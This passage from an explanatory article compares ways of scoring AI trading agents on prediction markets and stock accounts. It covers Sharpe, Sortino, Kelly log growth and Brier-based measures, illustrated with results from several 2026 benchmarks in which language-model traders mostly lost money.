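In Arora and Malpani's test, the rule-based trader made no trades on college football contracts. It finished well ahead of the language model on that set, but 62 cents behind the random trader, which bought three contracts. Across all four sets of Kalshi contracts, the rule-based trader gained $66.68, $64.10 of it from contracts on the price of Bitcoin.

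Their software calculates Sharpe ratios, but the published tables give profits. Treating each set as one observation, with idle cash as the reference, gives ratios of 0.53 for the rule-based trader, −0.82 for the random trader and −0.92 for the language model. Four observations are far too few to measure skill. The language model lost 22 times as much money as the random trader but has nearly the same ratio. Without the Bitcoin contracts, the rule-based trader's profit falls to $2.58 but its ratio rises to 1.02.

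In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a model could buy, sell or do nothing. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. The ranking uses account value, not the Sharpe ratio, so an untouched account would have come first. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined for the last three days with simulated money. It made no trades on Kalshi and gained 6.02% on Polymarket in that time.

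The six original models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost an average of 1.1% there, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi. On Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of contracts, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. More choice may have helped, but the Polymarket test was also half as long.

### When the reference is an index instead of cash

Stock traders have an obvious index to beat, unlike bettors on unrelated events. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage simulated accounts at live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model divided one account among cash and 15 US stocks and funds, and another among cash and ten Polymarket contracts. The paper calculates annualized Sharpe ratios from daily returns, using the Treasury yield as the reference for stocks and zero for Polymarket.

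All 21 models made money in stocks, with annualized Sharpe ratios from 0.60 to 2.64, but 17 of them lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best result in stocks, a gain of 6.25%, and lost 34% on Polymarket. Across models, the stock and Polymarket ratios were almost uncorrelated. One explanation is that the stock ratios mostly reflect a rising market, in which simply holding shares would have beaten Treasury bills. The main results can't test this because they include no stock index. An annualized ratio estimated from 50 days also has a standard error of about 2.2, which is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest stock ratios.

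*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) tests that explanation. Wang replayed three periods of 217 to 253 trading days and let six models trade 56 large US stocks once a week, holding as much cash as they liked. The main analysis covers 91 runs, because most models traded each period several times. The table gives average returns for the runs in which Wang hid company names and dates, followed by the difference from SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

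| Model | 2026 rally | Minus SPY | 2022 bear market | Minus SPY | 2020 crash and rebound | Minus SPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | −4.0 | +0.4% | +19.0 | +25.4% | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −4.3 | −3.7% | +14.9 | +0.9% | −16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −4.9 | −5.3% | +13.3 | +16.9% | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −5.8 | −8.4% | +10.2 | +13.7% | −3.5 |
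| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | −9.7 | +1.4% | +20.0 | +7.4% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −12.7 | −1.6% | +17.0 | +10.6% | −6.6 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, replacing idle cash with SPY changes a gain into a shortfall or a loss into a lead. The Sharpe ratio would usually change sign too, although the trades are the same. In 2022, Haiku 5.5 made only four trading decisions and was almost entirely in cash, yet it beat the index by 20 points. (Cash in this test earns the return on Treasury bills, so an agent that never traded would have finished slightly above zero.)

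Neither reference suits an account that is partly in stocks. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna's returns moved about 35% as much as the market's, so a fairer comparison is a mixture of 35% SPY and 65% cash. Wang makes this comparison with a regression that also adjusts for company size, growth stocks and recent winners. The agent's alpha is the return left after these adjustments, and none of the 91 alphas was significantly different from zero.

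For a single run this is weak evidence, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year and an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to pass. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any skill these models share is probably too small to be useful. Wang also replaced each stock that an agent bought or sold with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' actual decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th expected from an agent without skill.

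The rankings are as uncertain as the theory predicts. When Wang reran a model and changed nothing but the random seed, the two returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. For the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang started with, the 95% interval for the annual Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. This is the width given by a standard error of 1, which is usual for one year of returns.

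One account beat both references. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their system's simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The account also fell further from its peak than SPY did, which suggests it took more risk. It ran on fixed fallback rules, in a system that favours stocks with recent gains, so its success is poor evidence that a language model picked the stocks well.

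### How an account with a positive ratio loses money

As in Vovk's example, an agent that reinvests can lose money despite a positive Sharpe ratio. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes two such cases from the investment firm's own experiment. Four language models saw front pages of *The Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market moves removed. They could bet on the next move in US stocks and Treasury bonds, in either direction and with borrowed money, or stay out. Each model played ten 15-day games, starting each with $1 million. The Sharpe ratio is per day, and an account without bets stays at $1 million.

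| Model | Mean daily return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio per day | Approximate growth per day | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.5% | 33.3% | 0.31 | +4.9% | $2.59 million |
| ChatGPT | 3.9% | 19.4% | 0.21 | +2.0% | $1.47 million |
| Grok | 4.5% | 34.8% | 0.12 | −1.6% | $0.97 million |
| Gemini | 1.0% | 38.5% | 0.02 | −6.4% | $0.49 million |

Grok and Gemini lost money because gains and losses multiply. If an account gains 40% one day and loses 35% the next, its average return is +2.5%, but $100 becomes $140 and then $91. The loss applies to a larger balance than the gain did. With a mean return of m and a standard deviation of s, the growth rate of a reinvested account is roughly

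$$g \approx m - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

The formula comes from the logarithm of 1 + x, which is about x − x²/2 when x is small. Averaging this over many days gives the formula, if m² is small enough to ignore. The fifth column of the table shows the result for each model.

Now multiply every bet by a factor f. The mean return becomes fm, but the penalty becomes f²s²/2, so doubling the bets doubles the average gain and quadruples the penalty. Growth is highest at f = m/s² and falls to zero at twice that size. Since m equals the Sharpe ratio S times s, the account grows only if

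$$s < 2S$$

Grok's standard deviation of 0.35 was above its limit of about 0.25, and Gemini's 0.39 was far above its limit of about 0.05. Elm Wealth calculates that Grok would have finished with an average of $1.27 million if it had cut every bet by 60%, and Gemini with $1.005 million if it had cut every bet by 90%. These cuts would not have changed their Sharpe ratios.

In a further trial, Elm Wealth told more capable versions of the models to "read" the firm's own book on bet sizing before they played. Gemini's standard deviation fell from 53% a day to 10%, and its average final balance rose from $0.53 million to $1.30 million, but its Sharpe ratio rose only from 0.16 to 0.22. Claude, which had been betting less heavily, had nearly the same ratio as before (0.47, down from 0.50) but finished with $1.37 million, down from $3.34 million.

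The experiment is much better evidence about bet sizes than about forecasting. All ten games used the same 15 days, and Elm Wealth notes that Gemini played them much the same way each time. With 15 independent days, the standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio is 0.26, so even Claude's 0.31 could be luck.

The formula also explains how two agents in Yu and colleagues' test lost money on Polymarket despite positive Sharpe ratios. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.2% with an annual ratio of 0.14, and Claude Opus 4 lost 2.0% with a ratio of 0.09. A ranking by Sharpe ratio would put both above an agent that never bet. DeepSeek-R1's annual standard deviation was 143%, or about 9% a day. Over 50 days, its average returns add up to about 4% and the variance penalty to about 20%, which implies a loss of about 15%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4 gives a loss of 2.1%.

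### What agents do with real accounts

Theory and simulation take an agent's bets as given, so only a record of actual trading can show which bets it chooses, how large they are and whether it uses the option not to bet. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such record, from two groups of trading agents that the researchers' company ran for its users. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days, and only 16.2% finished with a profit. The agents could choose to do nothing at each step, and most of their owners would have been better off if the agents had never traded.

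The second group bet on crypto prices with borrowed money, mostly in simulated accounts. Its results were compared with those of human customers of the same exchange, rather than with cash or an index. In one week in August 2026, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the humans. Barton and colleagues found that the agents ignored risk when they chose how much to borrow. They sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been. In every group, the typical position was five times the money behind it. The typical return fell from −0.1% in the calmest markets to −1.0% in the most volatile.

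Losses were also very uneven. The exchange closed 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%) under its rules because the agent's money had nearly run out, and these positions accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades. If such closures had occurred independently, a record of 20 positions would have had about an even chance of containing none.

Live records also capture reactions to events that a simulation's designer might not think to include, but only if such an event happens during the test. Wang's replay of 2020 shows behavior that a calm period may not reveal and that could not have appeared in Yu and colleagues' 50 days. The agents had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14% when it reached its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

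All these records are short by the standards set out earlier. Detecting a true ratio of 0.10 takes about 785 events, which is more than seven World Cups would provide. A stock-trading agent would need eight years of returns, and developers replace their models long before then.

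## Other ways to score the same bets

Other scores rank the three good bets from the earlier comparison in different orders. The table assumes that each bettor knows the true probability. Its first two rows repeat earlier figures.

| Score | Favourite (97% at $0.95) | Near-even bet (55% at $0.50) | Longshot (2% at $0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per dollar | 0.021 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
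| Sortino ratio | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Log growth at the best stake | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |
| Brier score advantage over the market | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

### Average return with an interval

The simplest score is the average return, which is how much an agent gained or lost per dollar staked. It requires no assumption about attitudes to risk. If all agents stake the same amount on the same number of events, it ranks them by total profit.

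The weakness of the average return is that a few wins can determine it. If someone stakes a dollar on each of 100 longshots priced at 1 cent, every win raises the average return by 100 percentage points. If each bet has a true win probability of 2%, the expected return is +100%, but the bettor has a 13% chance of losing everything staked and a 27% chance of only breaking even. The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the average is useless after 100 losses, because the standard error is zero and the interval runs from −100% to −100%.

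In the Prophet Arena results, the five entries with the highest average returns have 95% intervals of ±9 to ±12 cents, while GPT-5, in sixth place, has an interval of ±4 cents. Only two of the other 19 entries have intervals as wide as the top five. A few large wins would produce this pattern, because they both raise the average and widen the interval. Claude Opus 4.1, in first place, also has an unusually wide interval around its forecasting accuracy, so it may simply have had fewer events. That explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o, which Yang and colleagues rank second by average return but 16th by accuracy.

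### The Sortino ratio

The Sortino ratio is for people who object that the Sharpe ratio counts large wins as risk. It divides the average excess return by the downside deviation, which includes only results below a chosen target. If the target is the return from not betting, the formula is

$$\text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar{D}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(D_i,0)^2}}$$

A winning bet contributes zero to the sum, and a losing one-dollar bet contributes 1. The downside deviation is therefore the square root of the share of bets that lose. For repeated bets at one price, the forward-looking ratio is

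$$\frac{p-q}{q\sqrt{1-p}}$$

When most bets lose the whole stake, the square root in the Sortino ratio's denominator is close to 1, so the ratio is almost the same as the average return. For the longshot, the ratio is 1.01 and the average return is 1.00. For favourites, the Sortino ratio is close to the Sharpe ratio because most of their variance comes from losses.

The Sortino ratio works best on a record like the earlier one with a single $49 win among 100 bets. That record scores 1.12, but would score 0.35 if the win had brought only $1, so the more profitable record ranks first. The monotone Sharpe ratio ranks the two records in the same order, but leaves out the part of a win above its cap. The Sortino ratio counts the whole win, so a lucky jackpot can dominate it just as it dominates the average return.

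It also ranks the two losing bettors from the earlier comparison sensibly. A, who loses 4 cents per dollar, scores −0.06, and B, who loses 20 cents, scores −0.20. But it doesn't fix negative ratios in general. Among bettors who all lose 4 cents per dollar, the ratio is −0.13 at a price of 95 cents and −0.04 at a price of 1 cent, so losing more often still improves the score.

For a bettor who never wins in a short record, the Sortino ratio is −1, while the Sharpe ratio is undefined. The Sortino ratio is still infinite for a bettor who never loses. It also doesn't prevent Vovk's paradox. An investor who gains 5% in 99 periods and loses everything in one has a Sortino ratio of 0.40, close to the Sharpe ratio of 0.38.

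Vovk finds that the Sortino ratio can also mislead when some returns are huge. If no single period loses more than 10%, an investor who ends up poorer can have a Sharpe ratio of at most 0.16 but a Sortino ratio of 1.005. The record that achieves this consists almost entirely of 10% losses, with an enormous gain in about 1% of periods. Vovk measures shortfalls from the investor's average return. The formula above measures them from zero, and the ratio of such a record then has no upper limit.

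### Log growth

Log growth is the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet changes wealth. It measures how fast wealth multiplies for someone who reinvests. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, it depends on the size of the stakes, so it scores how much the agent bets as well as which side it takes.

The stake that maximises log growth is known as the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who derived it in 1956. In the form used by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, a bettor who knows the true probability p stakes this fraction of wealth on a Yes contract priced at q:

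$$f^* = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

A win then multiplies wealth by p/q, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The average growth per event is

$$g = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

| Bet | Kelly stake | Log growth | Events to double wealth | Half the squared Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 40% | 0.0049 | 142 | 0.0069 |
| Near-even bet | 10% | 0.0050 | 138 | 0.0051 |
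| Longshot | 1% | 0.0039 | 177 | 0.0026 |

The near-even bet now comes first, narrowly ahead of the favourite. The last column shows how log growth relates to the Sharpe ratio. By the earlier approximation, staking a fraction f gives growth of about fm − f²s²/2, which is highest at f = m/s². Substituting that value gives

$$g \approx \frac{m^2}{s^2} - \frac{m^2}{2s^2} = \frac{S^2}{2}$$

For small edges, then, the bet with the highest Sharpe ratio also allows the fastest growth. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) finds that growth also depends on the squared Sharpe ratio for investments whose prices move continuously. Tepelyan and Lam (2026) find in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that when edges are very large, the best single bet is instead the one with the highest expected return.

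The approximation fails for the longshot because it assumes that each bet changes wealth only slightly. At the Kelly stake, a winning longshot doubles the bettor's wealth. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, but x − x²/2 with x = 1 undervalues the win at 0.50. For the favourite, a loss at the Kelly stake costs 40% of wealth. The approximation slightly understates the harm of this loss and gives a stake of 65% instead of 40%. The next term in the approximation is γ₃S³/3, where γ₃ is the skewness, so including it raises the estimated growth of longshots and lowers that of favourites.

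The size of the edge matters more here than the low price. If the same longshot cost 1.9 cents instead of 1, half the squared Sharpe ratio would be within 4% of the true growth.

The best argument for log growth is that it penalises overbetting, which the Sharpe ratio does not. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) compares maximising log growth with maximising expected wealth. When a bettor has any edge on a coin, staking everything on every toss maximises expected wealth but almost guarantees ruin. The Kelly stake, which maximises log growth, is only 2ε of the bettor's wealth on a coin that wins with probability 0.5 + ε.

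*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses log growth to score AI agents. It gave language models a simulated bankroll for the 2023–24 English Premier League season and rewarded them after each matchday with the change in the logarithm of their wealth. The models built their own forecasting software and bet at real bookmakers' odds, with a margin of about 5%. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model that bet only a penny each matchday would have beaten every model's average result.

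Several models lost their whole bankroll in some of their runs, which exposes a weakness of average log growth as a score. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such run makes an agent's average minus infinity, however well it did in its other runs.

The more basic objection is that log growth assumes one attitude to risk, in which halving a bettor's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. Many people would refuse an even chance of either, and that isn't irrational. Tepelyan and Lam note that the Kelly stake isn't optimal for every investor, even in the long run. A more cautious bettor on the near-even bet could stake 5% of wealth instead of 10%. This would halve the volatility and keep three quarters of the growth, but it would score lower on log growth.

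### Bets that depend on attitude to risk

One response is to choose the attitude to risk openly and derive the bets from it. Yang and colleagues describe a family of betting rules for an agent that must divide one dollar between Yes and No contracts. A number γ between 0 and 1 represents risk aversion, and the agent values a final amount w at

$$U_\gamma(w) = \frac{w^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma<1), \qquad U_1(w) = \ln w$$

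Let r be the agent's forecast, which may differ from the true probability p. Maximising the expected value of U gives the amounts a on each side:

$$\frac{a_{\text{Yes}}}{a_{\text{No}}} = \left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{1/\gamma}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1-1/\gamma}$$

| Forecast and price | Spent on Yes, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% at $0.95 | $1.00 | $0.98 | $0.97 |
| 55% at $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.55 |
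| 2% at $0.01 | $1.00 | $0.04 | $0.02 |

With γ = 0, the agent is indifferent to risk, and the rule becomes the forced bet in Prophet Arena's main test. With γ = 1, called log utility, the split no longer depends on the price, and the agent divides the dollar by its own probabilities, as in the earlier rule. This is the Kelly bet in another form. In the second row, 55 cents buys 1.10 Yes contracts and 45 cents buys 0.90 No contracts. The 0.90 pairs of Yes and No contracts pay 90 cents whatever happens, so the agent has in effect bet 10 cents on Yes and kept the other 90.

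If an agent with log utility gives probability r to an event priced at q, each dollar becomes r/q if the event happens and (1 − r)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of the first is ln r − ln q. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so this difference is the agent's log score minus the market's. For example, if an agent gives 70% to an event priced at 60 cents and the event happens, its dollar becomes $1.17, and the logarithm of 1.17 is ln 0.70 − ln 0.60, or 0.15. The equality holds on every event, so without fees, average log wealth equals average log-score advantage, and both rank agents in the same order.

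The expected value also has a simple form. Grady and colleagues write it as the market's distance from the truth minus the agent's, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$E[\text{log growth}] = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)$$

An agent's wealth grows only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the prices are. Suppose the true probability is 55%, the price is 50 cents and an agent's forecast is 65%. The agent bets on the right side, and its bets have a positive Sharpe ratio of 0.10. But it stakes 30% of its wealth instead of 10%, so its growth is −0.016 per event.

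Staking less can fix this. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half the Kelly stake is the same as betting the full Kelly stake with a forecast halfway between one's own and the price. At half stakes, the overconfident agent bets as if its forecast were 57.5%, which raises its growth to +0.004.

This link between bets and scores is general. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a rule is proper exactly when it measures how well someone would do by taking the best action for each forecast, given some utility function. The bets have to match the score, however. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes:

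| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Price | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The forecast is closer to the truth than the prices by squared error, but dividing a dollar among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities loses 28 cents on average. The forecast is worse than the market by log score because it gives only 4% to the most likely outcome. The betting rule that matches squared error, which is to buy contracts in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the prices, makes money on the same forecast.

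Utility-based rules make the attitude to risk explicit, but someone has to choose γ, and the choice can reverse a ranking. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, contracts cost 50 cents. Forecaster A always says 0% or 100% and is occasionally wrong. Forecaster B says 67% three quarters of the time and 0% otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as its forecasts imply. If A is right 99% of the time, then with γ = 0 it turns a dollar into $1.98 on average, while B turns it into $1.50. Under log utility, A scores minus infinity, because sooner or later it bets the whole dollar on the wrong side. If A said 1% and 99% instead, it would beat B comfortably even under log utility.

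### Scoring the forecast instead of the bet

Another approach drops the bets and asks whether the agent's probabilities are better than the market's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose this for AI agents that forecast Polymarket contracts. They argue that trading profit mixes forecasting accuracy with timing, bet sizes and appetite for risk. Their "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. With o equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score on one event and its expected value are

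$$(q-o)^2-(r-o)^2, \qquad (q-p)^2-(r-p)^2$$

An agent that copies the market price scores exactly 0, so copying is equivalent to not betting. The score uses every forecast, including those too close to the price to justify a bet, and it needs no betting rule.

To help explain why an agent beats the market, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split its advantage into better calibration and better separation of events that happen from events that don't. An agent can be better than the market at one and not the other.

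Their paper reports a simulation and no live results. It covers 50 rounds of seven contracts, or about 350 predictions per agent. Three simulated agents had noisy information about the true probabilities, two followed the market price with added noise, and one guessed at random. Some are named after real language models, but the names are only placeholders.

| Simulated agent | Average advantage over the market | Standard error |
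|---|---|---|
| Informed, best | +0.0049 | 0.0036 |
| Informed, second | +0.0041 | 0.0037 |
| Informed, third | +0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Market follower, better | −0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| Market follower, worse | −0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| Random guesser | −0.1390 | 0.0192 |

The test easily detected the random guesser, but none of the three informed agents was significantly better than the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that confirming differences this small would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

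They also calculate that 350 predictions are enough to detect an advantage of 0.02, assuming that forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points. An agent would have to be almost perfect to have that advantage, because one that disagreed with the price by 15 points every time and was exactly right would have an advantage of only 0.0225.

In general, it is harder to show that an agent is more accurate than the market than to show that its bets make money. The standard deviation of the score on one event is 2|q − r|√(p(1 − p)). For an agent whose forecasts are exactly right, dividing the mean by this gives

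$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{2\,|p-q|\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{|p-q|}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is half the Sharpe ratio of the corresponding bet. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of events required. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, a perfect forecaster of the near-even bet needs about 610 events to show a profit and 2,450 to show greater accuracy. To make money, the agent only has to be on the right side of the price. To win on accuracy, it has to be closer to the truth than the price is, so the test has to rule out a true probability of 52.5%, halfway between the two, and not just 50%.

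This difference also explains how the forecaster with the better Brier score can earn less. In the earlier example, the true probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents. Under forced betting, a forecast of 45% loses money and one of 90% makes money, because only the 90% forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability. Yet the 45% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 compared with 0.33, where lower is better. Both are less accurate than the market, which scores 0.25. If each forecaster instead splits its money by its own probabilities, both lose wealth over time, but the 90% forecaster loses it much faster, with log growth of −0.29 compared with −0.025, so the ranking by wealth matches the ranking by accuracy.

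The Brier score improves little when a forecaster finds mispriced longshots. A perfect forecaster gains 0.0025 on the near-even bet but only 0.0001 on the longshot, although the longshot doubles the bettor's money on average. The comparison with the market also uses the midpoint between buying and selling prices, and it may not be possible to trade at that price. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was slightly better than the market's 0.187, yet its forced bets lost nearly 6 cents per dollar.

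### Wealth as evidence

The last approach uses betting to test whether the prices could be right. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes replacing p-values with the results of bets. A sceptic starts with $1, bets at the prices under test and never risks more than the current balance. The factor by which the money multiplies measures the evidence against the prices. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

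If bets are priced fairly, an agent's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) states for any threshold and any length of play. Suppose the agent stops as soon as it has $20. Fair bets leave its expected wealth at $1, whatever it stakes. Wealth can't be negative, so if the agent reached $20 more than one time in 20, its expected wealth would be above $1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half.

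The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or a large sample, so it holds for any skewness and any number of bets. It also holds if the agent stops when it is ahead. Fees only make $20 harder to reach. The test therefore gives sensible answers in cases where the Sharpe ratio fails. An agent that wins all 20 of its bets at 95 cents has an infinite Sharpe ratio, but it would have only $2.79 even if it staked everything each time. It would need 59 wins in a row to pass $20.

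For a bettor with log utility, log wealth equals the log-score advantage over the market, so the same test applies to forecasts. A total advantage of more than ln 20, or about 3.0, counts as evidence at the 5% level. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) uses this connection to test models of brain-cell activity.

Betting can also produce an interval for the average return. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) tests each possible average by betting that it is too high or too low, and keeps the values that these bets don't reject. If a bettor buys 50 longshots at 1 cent and never wins, a sceptic who stakes everything against a win probability of 7.1% would turn $1 into $40, which is enough to reject that probability. The threshold is $40 instead of $20 because the 5% error is shared between the two directions. Lower probabilities are not rejected,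 so the bettor's true average return could be anywhere from −100% to about +610%. The usual interval would contain only −100%.

The test needs more data because it is so general. A bettor who wins 60 of 100 bets at 50 cents passes an ordinary 5% test, but even the best constant stake, chosen with hindsight, would have turned $1 into $7.49, short of the $20 needed here. At the growth rate of the near-even bet, reaching $20 typically takes about 600 events. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary when the number of bets is limited. A lower threshold is valid if the tester fixes that number in advance, but continuing past it can then produce too many false alarms.

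In this test, contracts that settle together count as one bet, because the sceptic can't reinvest the winnings from one in another. The test also has to count all attempts together. If 20 agents each start with $1 and the best finishes with $20 while the others lose everything, the group has only broken even. Shafer applies the same reasoning to a scientist who tries 20 experiments and finds one significant result.

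A poor result doesn't show that the prices are right, because, as Shafer points out, the sceptic may have chosen the wrong bets. The agent that forecasts 65% when the truth is 55% and the price is 50 cents would typically have about 20 cents left of its dollar after 100 events, even though it always bet on the underpriced side.
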